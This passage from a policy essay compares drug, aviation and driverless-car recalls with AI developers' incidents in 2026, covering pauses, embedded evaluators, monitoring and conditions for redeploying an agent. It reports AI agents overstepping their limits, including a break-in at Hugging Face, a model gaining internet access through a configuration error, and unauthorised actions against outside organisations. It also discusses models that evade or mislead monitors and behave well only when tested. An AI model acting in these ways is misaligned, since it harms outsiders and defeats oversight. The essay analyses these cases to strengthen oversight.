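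Researchers then re-examined the trial patients and found no more cases, so the FDA let a trial resume in February 2006. The re-examination gave evidence of how common the infection was, but not of how to prevent it. The FDA's *Questions and Answers on Natalizumab (marketed as Tysabri)* (2006), published the day the agency approved the drug's return, states that nobody could predict who would get PML and that no treatment existed. The agency didn't know whether the risk was lower for patients who took natalizumab alone, or whether it grew with longer use. FDAnews (2006) reports that the agency expected further deaths.

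The drug returned because it did a great deal of good. Studies had found it about twice as effective as the available medicines at preventing relapses, according to California Healthline's *FDA Approves Restricted Return of Tysabri*. The FDA also reserved it for patients whom other treatments had failed or harmed, who were likely to benefit most. As an invented example, suppose a drug gives one patient in 1,000 a fatal infection. If a death counts as 1,000 units of harm, the expected harm is one unit per patient. A patient with no good alternative might gain three units from the drug, which would justify the risk, while someone doing well on another drug might gain only half a unit and shouldn't switch.

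The FDA allowed only registered doctors, pharmacies and infusion centres to handle natalizumab, and only enrolled patients to receive it. Each patient had a brain scan before starting, so that doctors could later tell PML from ordinary symptoms of multiple sclerosis. Patients had check-ups three and six months after starting, then every six months. They were to take natalizumab alone, because combining it with other drugs that affect the immune system might raise the risk of PML. The FDA's *TYSABRI Risk Minimization Action Plan* lists both measuring and reducing that risk among the programme's aims. A restricted return to the market could therefore produce the evidence that regulators lacked when they allowed it.

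The FDA approved natalizumab's return to the market on 5 June 2006, about 16 months after its withdrawal. It had consulted an outside committee, which voted unanimously for the drug's return. The programme's weakest feature was that Biogen Idec and its distributor, Elan, ran it and reported to the agency, so the companies that sold the drug also collected the evidence about its safety. But nobody had to rely on the companies' assurance that they had removed the hazard, because everyone accepted that it was still there.

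### Cruise

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked hard but ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to seven miles an hour. Exponent, an engineering firm Cruise hired to find the cause, concluded that the car had mistaken the collision for a side impact, so it pulled over when it should have made an emergency stop. An error in its map also contributed, because the car did not recognise that it was already in the outermost lane.

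California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and commercial service on 24 October. The DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) gives two separate reasons. It found that the cars were not safe for the public, because dragging a person after a crash suggested that they might not respond properly when a pedestrian was involved. It also found that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the DMV, the company showed a video at a meeting on 3 October that ended when the car first stopped, and did not mention that the car had moved again. Officials learned of the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October.

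Cruise (2024) published a more forgiving account by its lawyers, Quinn Emanuel, who had interviewed 88 current and former staff and contractors and reviewed more than 205,000 documents. The lawyers found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the meetings with officials. Staff had meant to rely on the full video to inform officials, but poor internet connections probably disrupted playback in three meetings, and nobody described the missing part aloud. The lawyers blamed bad leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead. They had not interviewed the regulators, though, and couldn't determine conclusively which video the DMV had seen.

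Cruise also left the dragging out of a written report on the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, and a faulty connection is a less plausible excuse for that omission. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, reports that in November 2024 the company accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of submitting a false record with intent to influence the investigation. In Cruise's favour, its staff had given NHTSA the full video on the day they sent the first report, but they didn't correct the omission in a later report, ten days after the crash.

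To get its permits back, Cruise had to satisfy the DMV that it had corrected the problems behind the suspension. Fixing the software fault took about five weeks. On 7 November, the company recalled 950 vehicles for a software update, according to NHTSA (2023). Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash* quotes Cruise's estimate that, without the update, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles. That estimate would be hard to confirm by driving alone. By the rule of three, the fleet would need to drive 30 million miles, or about 32,000 miles per car, without such a collision to support even the more pessimistic end of the range.

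Cruise's lack of candour took longer to address. Its chief executive left, as did nine other employees, including leaders of its legal and government affairs teams. NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million and required extra reporting and quarterly meetings for at least two years. Federal prosecutors added a $500,000 fine and could revive the criminal charge within three years if Cruise broke its promises. California's utilities commission, which licenses passenger services, imposed its maximum penalty of $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which Cruise had withheld information, according to Claims Journal's *GM’s Self-Driving Cruise Unit To Pay $112K for Delaying Crash Report* (2024).

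Cruise restarted supervised driving on 14 May 2024, according to its *Equipment Recall Report* (2024). NBC Bay Area reports that its passenger permit was still suspended, with no date for its return, when the utilities commission imposed its penalty in June. On 10 December General Motors stopped funding the taxi service. GM (2024) blamed growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the service, and didn't mention the crash. Transport Topics' *GM to Wind Down Robotaxi Operations Championed by CEO Barra* describes the business as costly and "full of reputational pitfalls", so the crash may have contributed, but nothing published shows that it was decisive.

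### The car's behaviour and the company's candour

The terms of the DMV's suspension suggest that officials were worried about the safety of the cars themselves. According to the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), Cruise could continue testing with a safety driver on board. A regulator concerned only with the company's dishonesty would have had little reason to require a safety driver, whose role is to prevent harm such as a car dragging someone.

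Quinn Emanuel put more weight on Cruise's lack of candour, calling the suspension a "self-inflicted wound". That overstates the evidence, because the DMV could have suspended the permits on safety grounds even if Cruise had described the dragging on the first morning. Better disclosure might well have led to a shorter or narrower suspension, but that can't be tested.

The two reasons also overlap. The DMV complained that Cruise's omission made it harder to assess the cars' safety. This is a better argument than one based on broken trust, since a regulator that sees only part of a crash can't judge whether the repair is adequate. The software update was evidence of the company's ability but not of its integrity.

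The three fines totalled about $2.1 million, while General Motors expected to save more than $1 billion a year by restructuring Cruise. The fines alone were too small relative to Cruise's spending to give it much reason to report fully. The risk of losing permission to operate was probably a much stronger incentive.

Here is how the three cases compare on the four premises of the argument for restriction.

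| Premise | 737 MAX | Natalizumab | Cruise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fault is lasting | Yes, until Boeing changed the design | Yes | Yes, until Cruise updated the software |
| The returning product is the same | No | Yes | No, if the update worked |
| The remaining risk is too great | No, in the FAA's judgement | No, for patients without a good alternative, in the FDA's judgement | Yes, in the DMV's judgement in October 2023 |
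| The company's assurance is not enough | The FAA made its own findings | Nobody claimed a repair | Cruise's omissions gave officials further reason for doubt |

Natalizumab is the most instructive of the three cases. The drug was unchanged and its hazard remained, yet a total ban would have been wrong for some patients. Similarly, an AI developer that can't show it has removed a fault may still have a good case for limited use.

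### Locating the fault

Engineers could trace the 737 MAX crashes to a sensor and the software that relied on it, and Exponent could identify the Cruise car's error. AI developers can rarely trace a failure to a specific cause, as GPT-4o's flattery showed, so they usually can't offer a regulator the kind of repair that Boeing offered the FAA.

AI is closer to natalizumab in this respect, since doctors knew that the drug could cause PML but not which patients would get it. The lesson that still applies is to limit use to cases where the benefit is large and someone is watching for the known harm. But patients who took natalizumab bore the risk of death themselves and had to discuss the risks with a doctor first, while Hugging Face and the users of Australia's Medicare portal had not agreed to any risk. Choosing reliable customers won't protect outsiders like them, so a restricted return for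 an AI agent also has to limit what the agent can reach.

AI developers can apply two lessons from the 737 MAX review even if they can't locate the fault. Its engineers looked for other ways the same system could fail, and an AI developer can likewise test new situations instead of repeating the one that went wrong. The FAA also stopped relying on people to respond quickly. OpenAI's on-call staff saw an alert two weeks before the Hugging Face break-in and let the test continue. An automatic stop would have been a better safeguard than telling staff again to take alerts seriously.

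### Keeping the product fixed

When the FAA cleared the 737 MAX, it approved a particular design and ordered airlines to install it. Natalizumab left the market in 2005, and the same drug returned in 2006. AI products change so often, through new versions and new tools, that an approval that assumes a fixed product could soon be out of date.

Driverless cars have some of the same problem, because Cruise could change a whole fleet's software remotely. NHTSA dealt with this by requiring Cruise to report regularly and summarise any software update it expected to affect automated driving. Cruise also had to report how many vehicles were running, how many miles they had driven, and which traffic laws they had broken.

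An AI regulator could copy this arrangement almost directly. A developer that had put a model back into use would report each relevant change, along with the number of uses and the number of unsafe acts. Outsiders need the number of uses to work out a failure rate, which they could not do from the weeks of use that OpenAI reported for its long-horizon model. The difficulty is deciding which changes are relevant. Grok's remarks about South African politics came from a change to its instructions alone, so a developer should have to report changes to instructions and permissions even if it expects them to make no difference.

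### Failures that happen together

Comparing two sensors makes an aircraft safer because they rarely fail at the same time. To use invented figures, if each sensor fails independently on one flight in 100,000, both will fail on one flight in 10 billion. Engineers can often get very low failure rates this way from parts of ordinary reliability.

Two AI models may not be independent enough for one to serve as a reliable check on the other. Suppose a model attempts something unsafe in one task in 1,000, and a second model monitoring it misses one attempt in 20. If their mistakes are unrelated, an unsafe attempt goes unnoticed in one task in 20,000. But if the reasoning that misled the first model also misleads the monitor half the time, the figure is one in 2,000. Anthropic saw an extreme case of this when Mythos 5's written reasoning misled one of its monitors. A second check is still a good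 idea, but it should use different information from the model it is checking.

Copies of one product also share its faults. The FAA grounded every 737 MAX, and Cruise recalled all 950 cars after one dragged someone. This reasoning applies more strongly to AI, because every copy of a version has identical weights and millions may be in use. An incident involving one copy is evidence about all copies working under similar conditions. Unlike aircraft, AI agents can also influence each other, as they did in the attack on Hugging Face. A regulator should therefore ask for tests of many agents working together before allowing many to run at once.

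### Inspection from outside

The FAA could fly the redesigned aircraft and compare it with written standards, including how heavy the controls must feel. There is no agreed limit on how often an AI agent may exceed its permissions. An inspector can measure the rate, but somebody has to decide what rate is acceptable for a given use, and a developer would have an interest in setting it high.

AI inspectors may also have less time. The FAA's 60,000 hours amount to about 30 years of work for one person, and the grounding lasted 20 months. GPT-5.6 Sol was due to spend less than six months in ChatGPT, so a review as long as the FAA's would have continued after the model was replaced. AI inspectors will need to prepare their tests and arrange access in advance, so that they can spend the time after an incident on the fault in question.

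The finding about delegation largely holds despite these differences. Developers will keep running most of the tests, as Boeing did, because they have the equipment and the staff. But the regulator needs enough specialists to understand the results, and it should make the final judgement itself. Employees who do checks for the regulator also need protection from their managers, given the pressure that the international panel found at Boeing.

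A regulator that relies on a company's account of an incident can miss the most serious part. More than 100 people at Cruise knew about the dragging, but the DMV heard about it from another agency. An AI developer holds even more of the evidence, so after an incident it should have to hand over the complete record and a written summary of the worst thing the system did.

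## How a developer can regain trust

A complete record lets outsiders judge whether a developer deserves to be trusted again. But people often decide based on an apology or an explanation, before they have seen any record. Researchers have tested how well apologies and explanations restore trust.

### Apologies, denials and explanations

In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (2004), Kim, Ferrin and colleagues showed participants a job interview with an accountant accused of filing an incorrect tax return. In some versions the accusation was of not knowing the tax rules well enough, and in others it was of breaking them on purpose. The accountant then either apologised or denied responsibility. An apology repaired trust better when the accusation concerned competence, while a denial worked better when it concerned integrity. A likely reason is that anyone can learn tax rules, but one deliberate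 deception suggests more will follow. If evidence of guilt came out later, an apology was the better choice.

These results show which response restores trust, but that response may be dishonest. For example, a developer that had deliberately hidden an incident would do best to deny it if it expected nobody to prove otherwise.

In *When Robots Say No*, Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested how a robot's explanation for refusing a request affects people's trust in it. In the study, 38 people played a 20-minute firefighting game with a robot teammate. Halfway through, the robot refused a call for help. It told half the players only that it was busy, and the other half that it first had to help someone leave the building. It came back after 30 seconds and behaved normally for the rest of the game. Players rated their trust in it from 1 to 10 during the game.

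| Message | Before the refusal | Just after it | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| An explanation | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

The explanation did little to reduce the initial loss of trust, but players who received it regained nearly all the trust they had lost, while the others regained about half. A longer questionnaire, which players answered before and after the game, provides weaker evidence that the explanation helped. Scores fell by 6.4 points without the explanation and by 5.8 points with it. Falls this similar are not evidence that the explanation made a difference, although Webb and colleagues emphasise that only the fall without it was statistically significant.

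The robot was helping someone during those 30 seconds, but the players couldn't see that, so a false explanation would presumably have restored just as much trust. Webb and colleagues also describe an experiment by Bai and Chen, in which a robot repaired trust best when it blamed outside factors and worst when it admitted a failure of integrity. A developer therefore has a reason to blame a faulty test environment even if that wasn't the main cause.

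Trust is harder to repair after repeated failures. Esterwood and Robert tested apologies, denials, promises and explanations with a robot that kept failing. According to Webb and colleagues, none of the four fully restored people's trust in the robot or their view of its integrity, though the next failure may have come too soon for any repair to work.

### Trust measured by checking

People may not act on the trust they report. Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, avoided this problem by measuring how much AI agents spent on checking one another. Four agents played a series of escape games. Each knew the answer to one of four puzzles, and the team escaped if any agent volunteered all four correct answers. An agent could pay a coin to check a teammate's puzzle. A volunteer with a wrong answer died. If nobody volunteered, one agent died at random, so it was also dangerous to keep checking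 and never volunteer.

Three of the agents ran on the model under test, and the fourth followed a script that determined when it failed. Some models check more than others out of general caution, so Chen compared each model with the same model without memory of earlier games.

When the scripted partner was always right, the four most capable of the six models cut their checking by roughly 60 to 85 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped from 4.9 checks a game to 1.3, and GPT-5.1 from 2.8 to 0.4. One of the smaller models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, hardly changed. When the partner failed twice after three reliable games, Opus rose again to an average of 2.5 checks a game. Trust generally returned more slowly than it had formed, and for most models it had not fully returned by the end of the eleven games.

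The timing of failures mattered as well as their number. After two failures in a row, Claude Sonnet 4.6 aimed 57 per cent of its checks at the partner that had failed. After two failures far apart, it aimed 24 per cent there, about the share that partner would have received if checks were spread evenly. The samples were small, with ten runs for each pattern of failures and five for the reliable partner.

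Chen's way of measuring trust is easier to apply to companies than a rating out of ten. For example, a regulator that checks every release after an incident, and later only one in ten, has shown how far its trust has recovered. The speed of recovery in the experiments is much harder to apply to companies. The players saw the robot return within 30 seconds, and Chen's agents found out in every game whether they had escaped, but a developer's customers may never learn whether it ran a safety test properly. Laboratory experiments can therefore show that an explanation followed by visible good behaviour tends to help, but not how many months a company needs to regain trust or whether it deserves that trust.

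### Why a costly measure is better evidence

An apology is weak evidence that a developer has become more careful, because a careless developer can apologise too. Suppose outsiders think there is a 40 per cent chance that a developer is careful, and that 95 per cent of careful developers and 90 per cent of careless ones would apologise after an incident. An apology then raises the probability only to 41 per cent. If 60 per cent of careful developers but only 15 per cent of careless ones would accept a long pause in training, a pause raises it to

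(0.40 × 0.60) / (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.60 × 0.15) ≈ 73 per cent.

These figures are invented, but they illustrate that paying a cost is evidence of a developer's care only if a careless developer would be less willing to pay it. Even then, it shows effort rather than success, so outsiders also need to check the result. A penalty for breaking a promise gives the developer a reason to keep it after the public stops paying attention.

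The table applies these tests to the main measures that OpenAI and Anthropic offered in 2026. Embedded evaluators are outside examiners who work inside a company.

| Measure | Cost to the developer | Check by outsiders | Penalty if the developer breaks its word |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | Two weeks of some training, then about 20% more computing for parts of it | None reported before work restarted | None set |
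| OpenAI's September pause | A halt to its most advanced training until 1 October | None reported before work restarted | None set |
| OpenAI's notices to more than 100 organisations | Embarrassment and possible legal claims | Each recipient can search its own records | Depends on the laws that cover each incident |
| Anthropic's November pause | At least six weeks on its next model, and delayed launches | None reported | None set |
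| Embedded evaluators | Staff time, computing and exposure of secrets | Yes, within agreed limits | Mainly a critical report |
| White House accord | Depends on how each company carries it out | Promised, without agreed rules | None in law |

### OpenAI's August pause

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had stopped some of its training for two weeks. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that this was the first time the company had paused any AI development over safety. Smaller training runs and work on products continued, while its largest planned reinforcement learning runs stayed on hold. OpenAI restarted that work on 28 August.

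Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI assessed individual workloads before letting them resume. It isolated untrusted code more strictly, tightened network limits and reduced software's permanent permissions. OpenAI estimated that these safeguards increased the computing needed for the affected training by 20 per cent on average. Continuing to pay for that extra computing would be better evidence of commitment than the pause itself.

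The new rules also make pausing the default when staff aren't sure whether an alert is serious, which is an improvement on how they handled the June alert. Automated monitors should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the run. But the pause could still come an hour after detection, and by then an agent that acts every ten seconds could have taken 360 actions.

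Forlini reports that OpenAI called the safeguards "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Its Preparedness Framework, the company's main safety policy, had already committed it to pausing development once a model reached the Critical level, as Astra had. Keeping a difficult promise is better evidence of integrity than making a new one. But Axios reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework as its models approached or reached the framework's thresholds. Most of the document dated from 2023, so it may well have needed revision, but OpenAI could also use a revision to escape a commitment that had become inconvenient. Outsiders should therefore compare the old and new versions, and the old commitments should stay in force until they have.

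### The September pause and the review by METR and Redwood

In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to get limited internet access, so the tighter network limits OpenAI had announced in August had left at least one gap. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws. OpenAI says it fixed them and barred internet access during this training, which resumed on 1 October.

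Setting capable agents to attack the environment was a much better test than waiting to see whether another model escaped. The exercise uncovered a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression program, whose developers have since published a record of the flaw and released corrected versions. This lets outsiders partly confirm that the exercise was serious, but not that OpenAI's own environments are now secure. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, more than three weeks after it happened, too late for anyone else to check the repairs first.

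The day before that announcement, METR and Redwood Research reported several new weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since repaired every weakness affecting the safeguards it had in use, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. The obvious next step is for OpenAI to let them try the same methods again, because the only evidence of the repairs so far comes from OpenAI itself.

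Reuters also reports that, after reviewing its models' past activity, OpenAI informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. This is one of the strongest measures on the list, because it exposed OpenAI to complaints from people who might otherwise never have known. A recipient can check the notice against its own records. But nobody outside OpenAI can tell how many organisations should have received a notice and didn't, so OpenAI's review needs checking too.

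OpenAI also gave some victims practical help. After the July attack, it brought Hugging Face into its vetted access programme so that Hugging Face could use OpenAI's models to improve its defences. Unlike an apology, such help repairs some of the damage, but it doesn't show what OpenAI's next agent will do.

### Anthropic's November pause

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. According to Scripps News, it had also moved the initial training of its next model from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes Amodei as saying the reason was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", not a particular incident. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* reports that the launches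 were postponed because Anthropic's safeguards against misuse were not yet strong enough.

Anthropic planned to use the time to move more than 100 additional technical staff to safety and security work, and to build computing systems that better protect its models' weights from theft. It would also try waiting 14 days before using a newly trained model to help develop later ones. Amodei wants legislation to extend that wait to between 60 and 90 days. He worries that AI could soon build more powerful AI without human involvement. A few weeks earlier, METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year before.

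Amodei called the delays costly, arguing that six weeks is substantial when American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic had gone public on 19 November, and WPXI reports that its shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. Share prices move for many reasons, and an investor may reasonably value caution. However, if the pause made the company more valuable, a careless developer might also have paused. If half of careless developers would have paused, instead of 15 per cent, the pause in the earlier example would raise the probability that the developer is careful from 40 to only 44 per cent.

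The pause was still useful, whatever it showed about Anthropic's character, because an unreleased model can't harm customers. Anthropic said it would extend the training delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. That is better than a fixed date, but Anthropic judges its own progress. It could have published the test results it expected to see before January and asked an outside group to confirm them.

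### Embedded evaluators

In September Amodei had proposed a more lasting form of outside checking. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei warns against racing ahead on AI models* reports that he urged developers to give outside evaluators continuous access, similar to an employee's. The evaluators would verify safety practices, investigate incidents and examine a company's training process as well as its finished products. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

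Testers who see only the finished model find it hard to check a developer's claims about it. Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that without deeper access, governments and outside evaluators might soon struggle to verify claims about loss of control. A model that recognises tests may behave well in all of them even if its training rewarded it for getting round restrictions. An examiner inside the company might find evidence of this in the training records, which are out of reach for someone who can only send questions to the public product.

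Anthropic chose Faculty, a specialist AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and the two companies already ran a joint business group. In a public letter, evaluators argue that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the company it examines. This is a strong objection because an examiner whose parent company earns money by selling Claude-based services has a reason to avoid damaging Claude's reputation, even if its staff are honest. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would pay for their own work.

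OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out their terms:

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; can't publish what staff tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
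| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run in the first phase; a broader study of monitoring awaits agreement |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to find and correct faults in training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

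The topics are well chosen. Apollo, for example, will look for signs that training rewarded models for undermining their developer, and that models tried to do so during internal use. It can reach a useful conclusion even if OpenAI dislikes the answer. But Zvi points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which was a main purpose of embedding evaluators. That omission matters because, in an earlier incident, staff saw warnings and let a test continue.

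Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can often approve the members of the evaluators' teams and choose which staff they may question. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.) A company has good reasons to check the background of anyone who will handle its models' weights, but much less reason to choose which staff evaluators may question. An evaluator who wants to know why a test continued after an alert should be able to ask the person who was on call.

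That person also has to feel free to answer. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe OpenAI dismissed them for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni also says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Such fear would make even broad access less useful, whoever is right about the dismissals.

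Time is another limit. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They had so much material to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones quotes one of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, as saying that the agents' findings were often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. A four-month visit should let people check more of the evidence themselves.

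### Who decides what the evaluators publish

Amodei had said that evaluators should publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed editorial independence. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks as saying that both companies were still seeking strict control over publication as late as 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or carry them to rivals. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on.

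Anthropic told Reuters that it leaves methods, conclusions and publication decisions to evaluators it has worked with before. With new firms, it reserves the right to approve reports while the two sides get to know each other. OpenAI said it does not seek to approve whole reports but removes confidential information, and that evaluators may disclose whether it has made major cuts. Its agreement with Apollo goes a little further. OpenAI may ask Apollo to withhold confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions.

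The companies have legitimate reasons to keep some details out of a report. An exact account of how an agent escaped might help someone repeat the attack, and a rival could profit from details of a training method. But the same details may be needed to judge how dangerous a model is, a difficulty that a person with knowledge of past dealings described to Reuters. A developer can therefore remove the most damaging evidence for reasons that are partly genuine.

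An evaluator may also hold back without any instruction from the developer. METR and Redwood say that OpenAI's feedback led them to change the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report on Hugging Face, but that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed. They also acknowledge that, in making some decisions, they considered the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after an incident. This shows why access should not depend on the developer's goodwill, since an evaluator that expects to need another invitation has a reason to write a gentler report.

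A short statement about what is missing from a report can help readers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. Readers can't see the missing material, but they know that the evaluator did and that it didn't change the result.

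An opinion piece in the Financial Express proposes that an independent reviewer with security expertise should decide which details are too dangerous to publish. The developer could correct errors and ask for cuts, but the evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for each cut and any serious disagreement would stay on the record. This would address developers' concern about attackers without letting them suppress embarrassing findings. The reviewer would also need to rule on trade secrets, which developers cite as a reason for cuts more often than the proposal accounts for.

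### The White House accord

The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and other large AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September. The one-page accord includes independent evaluation as one of four safety measures. It is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding", and Reuters notes that it doesn't specify how companies should conduct these reviews. A company could therefore satisfy the wording by hiring a sympathetic auditor for a week.

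Critics can still hold the companies to the accord. OpenAI presented its November agreements as a way to keep its commitments under the accord, but didn't mention Altman's more demanding promise of access like an employee's. Zvi thinks OpenAI may well have met the accord's commitments but plainly did not keep Altman's promise. A vague agreement can therefore weaken a precise promise by giving the developer an easier standard to meet.

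### Conditions that an outsider could check

Suppose a developer wants to redeploy a coding agent that broke into an outside company's computers during a test. The developer has retrained the agent and proposes to offer it, without open internet access, to 200 vetted customers. The figures below are invented, but they show how someone could turn a promise to be careful into conditions that are clearly either met or not.

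The first step is to set an acceptable failure rate. If each task brings $2 of benefit and an unauthorised action against an outsider does $5,000 of harm on average, benefit and harm are equal at one such action in 2,500 tasks. Outsiders bear the harm without sharing the benefit, so the conditions require a quarter of that rate, or one in 10,000.

| Condition | What the examiner does | Result that blocks the return |
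|---|---|---|
| The system is the one that the developer describes | Compares hashes of the weights, instructions, tools and filters, and repeats this at random times after release | Any unreported change |
| The original cause is gone or contained | Replays the complete record of the incident, with changes that the developer has not seen | The agent goes after an outsider again and the safeguards do not stop it |
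| Failures are rare enough | Runs 30,000 varied tasks, none of them used in training | One unauthorised action against an outsider |
| The environment holds | Has a model at least as capable try to break out | Any working route to the internet |
| Monitors notice and stop unsafe actions | Plants 300 unsafe actions of different kinds | Any that the monitors miss or fail to stop within a minute |
| Earlier victims know | Searches a random sample of the past year's records | A serious incident that the developer missed or did not report |
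| The public can read the result | Publishes its conclusions, with an independent reviewer deciding on cuts | The developer blocks publication |

The figure of 30,000 tasks comes from the rule of three. If the agent fails once, the developer has to find out why and repair the fault before a new trial, because simply repeating the trial gives a bad agent more chances to pass by luck. A bad agent with a 5 per cent chance of passing one trial has about a 40 per cent chance of passing at least one of ten. The examiner should also report how often the agent seemed to recognise that it was being tested.

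By the same rule, if the monitors catch all 300 planted actions, they probably miss fewer than 1 per cent of actions like those. Meeting the one-minute limit requires an automatic pause, after which people decide whether to resume.

A regulator should choose the examiner, or at least approve a list from which someone other than the developer chooses. The developer can pay into a common fund instead of paying the examiner directly. The examiner should have no other significant business with the developer, should be free to question any employee, and should say what it could not check. Employees need protection from dismissal for answering honestly.

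The conditions continue after release. Any confirmed unauthorised action against an outsider would pause the agent automatically, and the developer would have to tell the victim within 24 hours. An agent with a true failure rate of one in 10,000 would have about a 95 per cent chance of being paused during its first 30,000 tasks. At a rate of one in a million, the chance would be only about 3 per cent, so the rule would seldom pause a good agent.

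The developer also needs to lose something if it cheats. Suppose it could save $20 million by changing the agent without telling the examiner, and the examiner would discover this half the time. The penalty would have to exceed $40 million to make cheating unprofitable. The developer could deposit the penalty with a third party before the agent returns, under a contract that awards the money based on the examiner's findings. Where a regulator has the power, it could make the conditions legally binding instead.

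If the agent completes its first 30,000 tasks without an unauthorised action, the developer could ask to offer it to more customers under the same limits. Restoring open internet access would need a new set of trials, because the old ones tested a system that didn't have it.
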